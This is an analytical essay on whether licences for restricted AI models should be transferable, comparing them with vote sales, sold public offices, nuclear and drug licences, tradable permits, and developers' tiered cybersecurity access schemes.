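James Tobin, an American economist, conceded that a good second-year graduate student could prove that vote sales benefit both buyer and seller. He still opposed them in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970), because a market in votes would give the rich more power to coerce everyone else. He accepted that people would buy unequal amounts of ordinary goods, such as furniture. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality: The Legacy of James Tobin* (Dimand, 2003) explains that he wanted to reduce poverty with cash payments that did not interfere with prices, and to distribute certain essential goods equally outside the market.

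Freiman answers that money already buys influence through donations and lobbying. He argues that if spending caps can control that influence, they should control vote buying at least as well, since the state could refuse to count votes bought above the limit. He also doubts that the poor would receive irresistible offers. In a county commissioner race in Dodge County, Georgia, votes sold illegally for $20 to $40, even though the margin of victory was only 31 votes out of about 11,000.

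Archer and Wilson (2014), in *Against Vote Markets*, point out that the ban on vote buying may be one of the rules that limit the influence of money, so Freiman can't assume the remaining rules would work as well without it. They also argue that regulation can't equalise the pressure to sell. The state could give every citizen the same sum to spend on votes, but $40 would still tempt a poor voter more than a rich one. Finally, they argue that society tolerates some unequal influence, such as that of newspaper owners, because preventing it completely would damage free speech, but they see no comparable value that requires a market in votes.

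The Georgia prices strengthen the second of these points. A buyer who can get votes for $20 needs very little money to change a close result, and the people who accept $20 are likely to be those who need it. A strict enough cap might prevent that, but *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (2017) argues that restrictions that strict would also remove the benefits that made vote markets attractive. Freiman himself says the question needs evidence nobody has.

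Someone might object to vote selling even if everyone were equally rich. Lippert-Rasmussen (2022), in *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, imagines three campers who agree to decide by majority vote whether to make fishing rods or bows. Two want rods. The third pays one of them to vote for bows, and bows win. The seller still thinks rods are the better choice, so his vote expressed only his preference for being paid. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the other camper who wanted rods has no duty to accept the result, because the group never fairly settled its disagreement over what to make.

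### The sale of public offices

The engineer's approval to use a restricted model on her hospitals' software is more like a public office than a vote, because she got it through her job. A judge or a tax inspector has powers that come with the post, loses them on leaving and normally has no say in who gets the post next. For centuries, though, some governments sold public offices.

From the sixteenth century, the French crown sold judgeships, tax posts and many lesser positions. After 1604, an office holder could be confident that his heirs would inherit his office if he paid an annual tax of one-sixtieth of its assessed value. By Ellerman's inheritance test, the office had therefore become property. There were roughly 70,000 such offices by the 1780s.

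The sales raised money that the crown would otherwise have had to borrow or collect in taxes. They also made judges fairly independent, since the king could not easily remove one without repaying the price. Montesquieu, who had inherited a judicial office and sold it, defended the practice, arguing that courtiers would sell the posts anyway and that chance would produce better officials than the prince's choice. But this independence also allowed the high courts to obstruct badly needed tax reforms, and judges collected fees from the people whose cases they heard. In August 1789, the National Assembly abolished the sale of judicial and municipal offices, declared that justice would be free of charge and opened public posts to citizens of any birth. It also promised to compensate the owners, which added to the debts of a nearly bankrupt state.

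France still lets notaries, who are public officials there, sell their offices with the state's consent. A retiring notary may present a successor to the justice minister and take payment from the successor, but the successor must be qualified and the minister makes the appointment.

Officers in the British infantry and cavalry bought their ranks, up to lieutenant-colonel, and sold them when they retired. A commission was less like property than a French judgeship was, because an officer's family usually got nothing for it if he died in service, and he lost what he had paid if a court martial dismissed him. The price therefore acted as a deposit against misconduct, and the sale funded the officer's retirement at little cost to the Treasury.

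Buyers needed the army's approval, but this check did not reliably keep out bad officers. Lord Cardigan lost command of one cavalry regiment in 1834 over his treatment of a fellow officer, and two years later he reportedly paid a fortune for command of another. The artillery and the engineers, whose officers needed technical training, did not sell commissions.

Britain stopped selling army commissions after Prussia's professional army had defeated France. Edward Cardwell, the war secretary, introduced a bill to abolish the sales. When the House of Lords stalled it, the government had Queen Victoria cancel the royal warrant that permitted them, with effect from November 1871. Parliament compensated the officers, even for the illegal premiums that many had paid above the official price.

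Both governments had to pay to take back what they or their predecessors had sold. A government that auctioned AI licences would probably face demands for compensation too, even if the terms let it cancel the licences without paying, because holders who had paid millions would have a strong reason to lobby and sue. The British deposit is still worth copying. An issuer could require a sum that the holder forfeits for misuse and otherwise gets back when she gives up the licence, without allowing the licence to be sold.

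Cardigan's career also shows that "transfer with consent" protects the public only if the issuer properly examines the buyer. An AI developer that approved every transfer for a fee would be using the cavalry's system, while one that required buyers to pass the same test as new applicants would be closer to the artillery's.

### Shares that lose votes when their owner sells them

Some companies give certain shareholders a personal right to extra votes, which a buyer of their shares usually doesn't get. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, and ordinary shares carry one. If he sells a special share, it generally becomes an ordinary one, so the buyer gets the same claim on the profits but a tenth of the votes. In France, shares in a listed company carry double votes once the same registered owner has held them for two years, unless the company has opted out. A buyer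 loses the extra vote, but an heir keeps it.

A licence to fine-tune could work in a similar way. Suppose a medical software firm has trained an add-on for a restricted model and wants to leave the business. It could sell the add-on and the servers, but its permission to run the model would lapse and the buyer would have to apply for his own. The firm would recover much of its investment without choosing the next licence holder. The buyer would offer less, though, because the add-on would be worthless to him if his application failed. The firm could limit this loss by making the sale conditional on the buyer getting permission.

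The arrangement prevents Zuckerberg from selling his extra votes, but it doesn't make him answerable to anyone for how he uses them. He controls most of the votes at Meta, and shareholders who dislike his decisions can't take those votes away. A ban on transfer may even entrench a holder, because he loses part of his power if he sells.

### Which arguments apply to a licence to run a model?

Mill's trust argument applies only to rights that give their holder power over other people. He therefore had no objection to secret voting in private clubs, where a member deciding whom to associate with owes nothing to anyone else. Someone who runs a model that drafts letters is much like the club member. Someone who runs a model that can break into hospital networks has a good deal of power over strangers, but it is a different kind of power from a voter's. A voter can lawfully bind other people, whereas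 the model's user can only harm them, which the law already forbids. The ability to harm people does not make someone a trustee, since anyone who owns a kitchen knife has it too.

The engineer is more like a trustee than like the knife owner because the developer withheld the model from the public and gave it to her so that she could protect patients' records. If she sold her access, she would profit from something she was given for other people's benefit. But a trustee may usually retire in favour of a suitable successor, provided that she doesn't sell the position. The trust argument is therefore a reason to stop her from picking a stranger and keeping the proceeds, but not to stop the developer from accepting a replacement for her. Her case also supports Mill's original conclusion better than voting does, because a provider of hosted access can record what she does with the model, and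 she needs secrecy less than a voter with a bullying employer does. Her hospitals' data would still need protection.

The argument from harm to others applies to AI access where misuse would mainly hurt third parties. Suppose the engineer's access is worth $2,000 to her and $6,000 to a stranger, who offers her $5,000. Together they gain $4,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance that he will use the model to shut down a hospital network, at a cost of $3 million, the expected harm is $30,000, but neither of them has to take it into account. The threat of a lawsuit would make him do so only if the hospital could identify him and he could afford to pay. Attackers are often hard to find and unable to pay $3 million.

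If vetting the stranger reduced the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would fall to $300 and the sale would be worth allowing. Vetting would not have protected the 101 voters, because the damage came from one person controlling a majority, and a buyer with a clean record could still have used his 51 votes to impose the measure. In the AI case, most of the danger comes from who the buyer is and what he does, and the developer can investigate both. So the harm argument justifies a complete ban on selling votes more easily than a complete ban on transferring AI licences.

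The difference also has an economic reason. Casella and Macé warn against treating a vote as an ordinary tradable good, because its value lies in the influence it gives, which depends on how many votes everyone else holds. The engineer, however, can find a flaw in her hospitals' software no matter how many other people have access to the model. A market in licences could therefore work much more like a market in ordinary goods, at least for uses that don't put others at risk.

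The equality argument against selling votes doesn't support a selective licence. A ban on selling votes preserves equality because every adult citizen starts with one. If a developer approves 500 security specialists and rejects everyone else, a ban on selling licences only preserves that inequality. If access to a capable model became essential to ordinary life, Tobin's reasoning would instead support giving everyone the same basic allowance, which nobody could sell. The fear that a few people could use AI to seize power is a separate matter, since a small group of carefully vetted holders might be as dangerous as a small group of buyers. Lippert-Rasmussen's argument doesn't apply either, because an engineer who runs a model isn't settling a disagreement with anyone.

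The comparison with votes is least useful on revocation. Some countries suspend prisoners' right to vote, but democracies don't take that right away because someone voted badly, and under a secret ballot officials don't know how anyone voted. They have good reason for this restraint, because a government that could cancel people's right to vote would be tempted to start with its opponents. If that reason applies to AI licences, it counts against letting an issuer revoke them at will.

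Public office is a better comparison here, because governments regularly dismiss officials, though some are harder to remove than others. A president can usually dismiss a minister quickly, but removing a judge takes a special procedure, because judges sometimes have to rule against the government. Most AI licence holders are in neither position. But a security researcher who uses a developer's model to look for flaws in that developer's products, and publishes what she finds, has some claim to similar protection against losing her licence.

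## Which licences for other activities can be transferred, and why?

Unlike the rights of voters and judges, most licences let someone do something dangerous or use something scarce, and lawmakers have had to decide for each whether the holder may transfer it. An American nuclear power plant, for example, needs one licence for the company and another for each person at the controls, and the rules on transferring them differ.

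### Nuclear plants and the people who run them

The company that runs a nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act, titled *Inalienability of licenses* in the U.S. Code, nevertheless lets the company transfer the licence if the NRC first obtains full information, finds that the transfer complies with the Act, and consents in writing. The rule covers involuntary and indirect transfers, so a bankruptcy sale or a takeover of the company also needs consent.

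Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of licenses*, the buyer of a nuclear reactor must give as much information about its identity, technical competence and finances as a first-time applicant would, but it doesn't have to show again that the reactor is well designed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore assesses both the plant and the company for the original licence, but only the new company when the plant is sold. Congress could do the same for AI. If an approved model were sold, the tests on it would still count, but the buyer would have to qualify before running it.

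A reactor operator, the person at the controls, can't transfer her licence even with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* limits her to one facility and the controls that the licence lists. It expires after six years, or sooner if she leaves her employer or the employer decides she no longer needs it. An operator who moves to another company's plant needs a new licence, even if the reactors are similar.

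To remain active, a licensed operator at a power reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working on her own again. She also has a medical examination every two years and a practical test every year. By comparison, an AI developer that checks a customer's identity once and leaves the account open for two years knows very little about whether the customer is still a suitable user.

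The NRC can consent to the transfer of a plant licence because the approved plant remains when the company changes. An operator's licence certifies only her own training, health and record. Anyone who replaced her would have to pass the same tests, so transferring the licence would save no work.

A licence tied to a role doesn't always require the state to examine each person. The NRC's newer rules include a "general licence" for a class of operators at reactors that depend less on human action to contain an accident. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of individual applicability*, the general licence stops applying to an operator once she no longer works in a job that may involve the controls. For individually licensed operators, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Expiration and renewal of operator and senior operator licenses* keeps the older rule that the licence ends when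 the employment does. An AI developer could similarly approve a hospital's whole security team and let the hospital decide who belongs to it. This would save the developer work, but the developer would have to trust the hospital to remove people promptly when they left.

The owner of a nuclear plant can mortgage it like ordinary property. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Creditor regulations* (2012) gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent in advance to mortgages on privately owned plants, provided lenders obey the same restrictions as everyone else. If a power company defaulted on a $2 billion loan, the bank could enforce its claim to the plant, but it could not start running the reactor. It would have to find a qualified operator. The loan is still worth making because the plant is very valuable to a company that can get the licence.

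### Drugs, planes and cars

American doctors who prescribe controlled drugs, and companies that make or distribute them, must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under the *Ensuring Compliance Against Drug Diversion Act of 2021*, the registration ends when the holder dies, legally ceases to exist, stops practising or trading, or surrenders it. The holder can transfer it only with written consent and on conditions set by the Attorney General, and the new holder may not handle the drugs until the consent arrives.

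A doctor's registration is personal by Ellerman's inheritance test. The test has no equivalent of death for companies. The Act provides one, but an insolvent company can continue to exist while a liquidator sells its assets, so the written consent requirement is still needed to stop the liquidator from selling the registration to the highest bidder.

A holder who closes down without a successor must return the certificate and any unused order forms. This is sensible because someone else could use the forms to order drugs. An issuer of AI licences would have a similar reason to cancel passwords and access keys when a licence ended, rather than relying on the former holder to stop using them.

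A pilot's licence is personal, but it isn't tied to a job. An American pilot who moves from one airline to another keeps her licence, though she needs a current medical certificate and a further qualification for each type of large aircraft she flies. To carry passengers, she must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A driving licence has fewer conditions. Most drivers pass one test and can then drive any ordinary car for decades.

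How closely a licence ties its holder to one machine seems to depend partly on how much the machines differ. Someone who can drive one small car can drive almost any other, while a reactor operator must know a particular plant's procedures. The hospital security engineer, by contrast, would be just as skilled at another hospital or at the games company, so a developer that ties her approval to her job is checking her intended use of the model more than her skill.

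### Permits that people trade

New York has capped the number of yellow taxis since 1937. Each taxi must carry a medallion, a metal plate that shows it is one of the permitted number, and there are now fewer than 14,000. An owner can sell a medallion with the city's approval. At the peak in 2014, medallions sold for more than $1 million each. By 2021 some had sold for less than $100,000, because drivers for Uber and Lyft could carry passengers without one and because reckless lending had pushed up the earlier prices. Taxi drivers need a separate city licence, which they can't sell.

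Sulphur dioxide allowances are even easier to trade. Each one permits a power station to emit one ton of the gas. Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to keep the allowances it issued from 2000 onwards within 8.90 million tons a year, with some exceptions. Power companies can sell allowances to anyone. A sale takes effect once both parties have signed a certificate and the EPA has recorded it.

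The EPA does not need to check whether the buyer is competent. If two power stations hold 10,000 allowances each and one sells 4,000 to the other, they can still emit only 20,000 tons between them. Location matters because people downwind breathe the emissions, but Congress dealt with that separately. A station must meet local air-quality rules and comply with its operating permit, however many allowances it holds.

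A fishing quota usually gives its holder a share of the total allowable catch, which is how the Center for Agriculture and Food Systems' *Fair Shares* (2026) describes the federal permits called individual fishing quotas. If the total is 10,000 tonnes, a holder with 2 per cent can catch 200 tonnes. If regulators cut the total to 6,000 tonnes to protect the stock, she can catch 120. They have reduced what she may catch without cancelling her permit or finding her at fault.

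Trade in fishing quotas is more restricted than trade in sulphur dioxide allowances. The U.S. Code requires the regional councils that manage fisheries to set criteria for sales and leases and to limit the share that any one holder may acquire. Buyers must meet the programme's eligibility rules, and so must a lender that takes over a quota to recover a debt. The councils may also auction quotas, but they have to consider small vessels, crews and fishing communities when allocating them.

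Radio spectrum is scarce because two strong signals on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. In the *Radio Act of 1927*, Congress provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", and the U.S. Code keeps that wording in *License for radio communication or transmission of energy*. The government now auctions many spectrum licences, and companies bid about $81 billion in one auction that ended in 2021.

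Buying a radio licence from its holder requires the consent of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Under section 310(d) of the communications title of the U.S. Code, the FCC must find that the sale serves the public interest and must treat the buyer as if it were applying directly. But it may not consider whether another company would serve the public better. A similar rule would be useful for AI licences. A developer that sells its own security services could then reject an unfit buyer, but it could not reject a competent competitor just because it preferred another firm.

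### Tradable permits that the government can cancel

Congress made all three of these federal permits tradable without making them secure. An allowance to emit sulphur dioxide "does not constitute a property right", and the government can terminate or limit it. The government can revoke a fishing quota at any time under the statute without compensating the holder. A radio licence gives its holder no rights beyond its terms and duration. A holder can therefore sell a valuable permit that the government could cancel the following year, and the buyer presumably considers that risk when deciding what to pay.

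In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) recommend that regulators who require approval for AI models define what "entitlement" a laboratory has to develop them and when it begins. Congress defined the entitlement briefly in the fishing statute. One sentence in an AI statute could likewise establish that a licence is a permission rather than property and that its holder has no claim to compensation if the issuer ends it. The holder might still deserve a hearing first, as quota holders get before losing their quota for breaking the rules.

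Such wording doesn't determine whether the government will compensate holders in practice. Sulphur dioxide allowances sold for more than $1,000 in 2005 and for almost nothing by 2012, after regulators moved towards tighter limits that the old allowances could not be used to meet, and the owners bore the loss. But when the FCC wanted satellite companies to vacate some valuable frequencies early, it arranged for the new users to pay them up to $9.7 billion. New York taxi drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy medallions went on hunger strike in 2021, and the city agreed to back a plan that cut many of their debts to $170,000.

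In the satellite case the government needed the holders to cooperate quickly, and in the taxi case the holders had strong public sympathy. Holders of AI licences could be in either position. A hospital that had reorganised its security around one model would attract sympathy if it lost access, and an issuer that needed a company to hand over or delete a copy of the weights might well pay it to do so.

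### Fitness and quantity

Licences that certify a holder's fitness tend to be personal, while permits that ration a total quantity tend to be tradable. If a safe driver sold her licence, the police would learn nothing from it about how safely the buyer drives. Sulphur dioxide allowances can be traded because a ton emitted counts the same towards the national total whoever owns the allowance.

| US licence or permit | What the issuer mainly controls | Can the holder pass it on? |
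|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator's licence | Fitness | No |
| Pilot's or driver's licence | Fitness | No |
| Registration for controlled drugs | Fitness | Only with written consent |
| Nuclear plant licence | Fitness of the company, safety of the plant | Only with written consent |
| Radio licence | Quantity, with a check on the buyer | Only with consent |
| Fishing quota | Quantity, with limits on who may hold it | Yes, under each programme's rules |
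| New York taxi medallion | Quantity | Yes, with the city's approval |
| Sulphur dioxide allowance | Quantity | Yes, to anyone |
| Drug manufacturing quota | Quantity | The holder can give it up for the issuer to reallocate |

The licences in the middle of the table fit the pattern less neatly. A nuclear plant licence certifies fitness, yet a company can transfer it, though this is only a mild exception because the NRC assesses the buyer almost as it would a new applicant. Radio licences and fishing quotas are exceptions in the other direction, because they ration something and the issuer still cares who gets it. Pennsylvania's liquor licences are similar. The state limits their number in each county according to population, and a bar owner can sell hers only to a buyer the state's liquor board approves.

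Drug manufacturing quotas fit the pattern worst. The DEA sets a total for each of the most tightly controlled drugs and gives each maker a share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reduction in individual manufacturing quotas*, it may cut a maker's share at any time to keep the shares within the total. A maker with too large a quota can give up the surplus, rather than sell it, under the Code's *Abandonment of quota for Individual Manufacturing Quota*. The DEA may then divide the surplus among the other makers in proportion to their quotas. If she gave up 100 kilograms, two other makers with quotas of 300 and 100 kilograms could get 75 and 25 kilograms respectively. She receives no payment under this procedure, so she has little financial reason to give up the surplus.

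Rationing therefore doesn't require a market. Fitness and quantity seem to be separate concerns, and an issuer may have either or both. An issuer concerned with fitness has to check the next holder, while one concerned with quantity has to make sure that the seller's right shrinks by as much as the buyer's grows. An issuer concerned with both can combine the checks in one licence, as the FCC does, or use two instruments, as New York does with its taxi medallions and drivers' licences.

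### What an AI licence would control

For the models that worry governments most, the main concern is whether the licence holder is fit to use them. The hospital engineer and a criminal could send the same number of requests to the same model, and the difference in harm would come from how they used the answers. Capping the number of users would not help much if the criminal were one of them.

Quantity matters in a few cases. A provider has limited computing power, so it may have to restrict how much each customer uses, but it can do that by charging an ordinary price. A government might want to limit the total computing power that companies spend on using AI to develop better AI, much as the SAFE draft would let officials limit the growth of capabilities. There is also a reason to limit how many organisations hold a dangerous model's weights, even if all of them are trustworthy, because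 each copy could be stolen. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 10 per cent with 10 holders and about 39 per cent with 50.

If a government wanted to limit both who used a model and how much they used it, two instruments would probably work better than one. Each user would need a personal licence, which they could not sell, and an allowance of computing power, which they could sell to another licence holder. A hospital group that had 10 units but needed only 4 could sell the other 6 to a bank. The sale would take effect once the issuer recorded it, and the issuer would refuse to record a sale to anyone without a licence. If the bank later lost its licence, it would have to stop running the model, but it could still sell its allowance and so would not lose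 everything it had paid for.

I would be wrong to make computing power sound as uniform as sulphur dioxide, though.

The same unit of use can help patch hospital software or attack it, so the issuer could infer very little about the total danger from a cap. For most models a cap would be pointless, because uses such as drafting letters don't need rationing.

### Cars, drivers and copies

The law separates a car from the permission to drive it. An owner can sell her car, borrow against it or leave it to her son, but her driving licence does not pass with it. The new owner needs his own licence, which requires passing a test, to drive the car on public roads. Cars can therefore be sold to the people who value them most without changing who is allowed to drive, which is part of the appeal of proposals for an "AI driver's licence".

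Chips fit this scheme fairly well. A chip can be in only one place, and a company that sells it no longer has it. The buyer gets the capacity to run a model, but not permission to run any particular one. The comparison is weaker for rented chips, because the user may be a stranger in another country who never touches the machine. The rental company would then have to check the user's licence before giving access, as a car-hire firm does.

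Hosted access is also like car hire, because the customer has no machine to sell and could pass on only her permission to use one.

The comparison with drivers is also imperfect because a driver can drive only one car at a time, while a licensed user with enough chips can run a thousand copies of a model at once. Testing her judgement doesn't limit how much she can do. She may also leave the model to work unsupervised for hours, which makes her more like the owner of a fleet of driverless taxis than a driver. California licenses the companies behind such vehicles because passengers can't control how the vehicles drive.

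The comparison fails for weights because they can be copied. Selling a car leaves the number of cars unchanged, but a company that sells its weights can send the buyer a copy and keep the original, so after ten such sales there may be eleven working copies. The company could promise to delete the original, but the issuer would have no reliable way to check. A cap of 50 licences would therefore not guarantee a cap of 50 copies, even if all buyers passed the vetting and all sellers gave up their licences.

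For a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, the law would have to control possession of the weights as well as their use, as it already does for some other things. Section 184 of the US Atomic Energy Act covers the right to use or produce special nuclear material, such as plutonium, and a pharmacist can't sell morphine to someone without a prescription, even if he promises not to take any until he has one. A buyer of restricted weights would likewise need a licence before receiving them, whereas someone can buy a car before passing a driving test. Even these comparisons understate the risk, because model weights, unlike stolen morphine, don't get used up.

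## Why tie access to a vetted person and a role?

Like a pharmacist asked for morphine, the developer of a model that finds flaws in software can't judge a request by its wording alone and has to rely on what it knows about the person asking. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for companies joining its cybersecurity programme, suggests that new members test their access by asking the model for a working demonstration of an attack on a known flaw. A model with its usual safeguards may refuse and offer to build a defensive check instead, while a model with the special access switched on may respond to the same request by writing the demonstration.

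The case for tying access to a vetted person and a role is that some uses of a powerful model can harm outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations using its Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June 2026. A list of such flaws can help a software company fix its product or help a criminal break into it. The risk therefore depends on who has the list and what she is working on, so a sensible developer checks both before approving anyone. If she could then sell her approval, the buyer would get access without being checked. So the approval should stay with the person the developer checked, and end when she stops doing the work that justified it.

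Free resale would do more damage than this suggests, because attackers would be overrepresented among the buyers. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, 20 of them are attackers, and vetting turns away 16 of the attackers and nobody else. The approved group contains 4 attackers among 9,984 people, or about 1 in 2,500, compared with 1 in 500 among the applicants. If holders could sell to anyone, the 16 rejected attackers would be among the keenest buyers, since the honest applicants would already have access. Like Ellerman's argument, this one doesn't apply to sales to buyers whom the developer has vetted.

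Approvals should end with the job because unused ones accumulate, even though an engineer who leaves security work is no less honest than before. If 15 per cent of holders leave security work each year and no approval lapses, then after five years 56 per cent of the original approvals will belong to people who no longer need them. Most of those people will do no harm, but a thief could take over any of their accounts, and hardly anyone would lose by closing those accounts.

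### Accountability and least privilege

A developer that knows who holds each approval can trace a harmful request to a particular person. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of its Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Those records are much more useful if one identifiable person uses each account, and users who know they can be identified have a reason to be careful.

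Accountability requires knowing who holds an approval, but the holder can change. The Environmental Protection Agency knows who owns each sulphur dioxide allowance because it records every sale. An AI developer could keep a similar register and use it to find out who held an approval at the time of an attack. Accountability is therefore a good reason to ban secret transfers, but a weak reason to ban recorded ones.

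Tying access to a role has better support from the principle security specialists call "least privilege", which is to give each employee only the access her job needs. Suppose a hospital group has 8,000 employees, of whom 12 do security work, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a given year. The group could expect attackers to gain the special access about eight times a year if all 8,000 accounts had it, but only about once every 83 years if just the 12 security accounts did. The other 7,988 employees may be just as trustworthy, but giving them access would add risk without helping anyone do her job.

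Anthropic gives its customers similar advice in *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide to the scheme that relaxes safeguards for security professionals. It recommends the highest level of access only for the few people whose work is still blocked at the level below, and no relaxed safeguards for employees who do no security work.

### How OpenAI's Daybreak works

Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, includes a scheme that makes models refuse fewer requests from approved users. As OpenAI described it in late November 2026, the scheme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking that a flaw has been fixed. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on the customer's own systems, or on systems whose owners have agreed, and for controlled research into new flaws.

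The tiers also differ in which models they affect. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests with either tier, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does so only with Red. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, users need Red and then a further approval. Neither tier removes every safeguard.

Individual adults, businesses and governments can apply for Blue. OpenAI currently offers Red only to businesses, although a few individuals have it as an exception. According to OpenAI's advice on failed applications, an individual needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key, which is a small device for logging in.

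If the hospital group wanted Blue for its security engineer, one of its administrators would have to apply. Persona, an identity-verification company, would check the business. OpenAI would then consider the intended work, the risks and, among other things, "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". If OpenAI approved the group, its confirmation would identify the workspace (the group's shared account) or the project (a separate area with its own credentials for the group's software).

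At that point nothing would have changed for the engineer, because OpenAI leaves the new access off by default. The workspace owner has to enable it for particular roles, and OpenAI advises leaving it off for everyone else. In OpenAI's coding application, the engineer must also turn it on before making a request.

The hospital group therefore holds the approval, and the engineer uses it through a role the group has assigned her. When she leaves, an administrator can give the role to her replacement. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing or selling access to third parties, offering it to their own customers or building it into a product, but this ban barely restricts transfers within an organisation. In that respect the arrangement resembles the general licence for some reactor operators.

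The employer determines how reliably access ends with the role. OpenAI requires single sign-on for Red, so employees reach it through their company login. If the hospital group closes the engineer's login on her last day, she loses Daybreak too. If she moves to the payroll department, her login still works, and she keeps the access until somebody remembers to change her role. An individual's approval is less closely tied to a job. She can change employers without affecting it, but she can lose it by changing her plan or turning off the required account security. She then has to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

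Buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, so the approval is personal, even when the holder is a company. But the ban on selling access doesn't expressly cover the sale of the company itself.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic initially chose the organisations itself instead of inviting the public to apply. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

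In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, subject to security requirements. According to Anthropic, a successful attack on any of the new members' software could be catastrophic, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is close to Ellerman's idea of a functional role, since a water company qualifies because of what it looks after. But having such a role is different from having a clean record. A company can be essential to millions of people and still be careless with passwords, which is presumably why Anthropic also set security requirements.

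Everyone else can use a version called Fable. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, except that Fable has safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas. Outside those areas the public loses little. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. A vetted organisation mostly gets an exemption from the safeguards, much as an ambulance driver gets an exemption from the speed limit. Her exemption applies only while she is doing that job, and it would be odd to let her use it off duty or sell it.

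Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June both companies were converging on this kind of selective access. The government also took part, approving the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after that month's export controls. In October, Anthropic reorganised its verification scheme into three tiers, which resemble OpenAI's two.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users |
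|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Defence, such as malware analysis and checking repairs | Individuals, businesses, governments | Chosen by the organisation's owners |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Authorised attacks and research into flaws | Businesses | Chosen by the organisation's owners |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Defence, much as for Blue | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
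| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorised attacks and development of attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access must attest that it does background checks and that its staff work on devices the company controls. It also must prove that its testers are real, for example with professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. But Anthropic doesn't do the background checks itself, so it depends on the company's honesty about them.

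User limits help keep access tied to current staff. If an organisation exceeds its limit, its workspaces lose access until it removes someone, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. A hospital group at its limit of 75 users would have to remove a departing engineer before adding her replacement. On Anthropic's Team plans, however, the approval applies to every user, so a small company can't limit it to the people who need it.

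The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also explains why Anthropic might refuse an applicant. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities, or whether an organisation could be forced to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on. This extends the argument for vetting from the holder to everyone who could get the capabilities through her, and may be a good reason to refuse even an honest applicant.

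Some users don't need this vetting. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user give the model instructions directly. Anthropic therefore lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos through a separate product, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. A hospital that only wants repairs can use that product without an engineer who has special access. An attacker who scanned stolen code could still use the list, but he couldn't tell Mythos to write the attack. Where this arrangement works, the developer can sell the service widely and save personal approvals for people who need to instruct the model.

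### The "AI driver's licence"

An older proposal, made when GPT-4o was among the best models, would license far more people and check much less about them. Anyone who wanted to use an "advanced" AI system would first need an AI driver's licence, which they would get by taking an online course in safe and ethical AI use, passing an exam and proving their identity. Its advocates estimate that this would take five to twelve hours. An international body such as the ISO, which sets technical standards, would decide what the course had to cover, and independent organisations would issue the licences. AI providers would have to check that their customers had one, and governments would audit the providers and punish violations.

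A single class of licence would cover all advanced systems. It would normally be permanent, though its advocates accept that fast progress in AI might justify an expiry date. It would be personal but not tied to a job, so a nurse could keep it if she became a security consultant.

An exam can reduce harm caused by ignorance, but it does little to stop deliberate misuse, since a competent criminal can learn the right answers. The advocates cite a correlation between background checks on American gun buyers and a 15 per cent lower homicide rate, but they would leave background checks out of the AI licence because of the cost and delay. For a model that can break into hospital networks, a background check would be more useful than an exam.

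The proposed scope has a similar weakness. The advocates suggest covering systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which include software for choosing job applicants and assessing borrowers. A licence with this scope could cover a recruiter who doesn't realise that her software is unfair to older applicants, and a short course might well help her. But the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so the licence could miss a hacker who uses one.

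### What vetting doesn't find out

A passport shows who an applicant is and a company register shows that her employer exists, but neither shows what she plans to do. Developers also ask applicants about their plans, but an attacker can claim to do the same defensive work as an honest applicant. Vetting should therefore work best against known criminals, whose records may expose them, and people with invented employers. It should also deter some people who would misuse a model anonymously but not under their own names. It will be less effective against someone with a clean record who works for a foreign intelligence service and doesn't fear prosecution.

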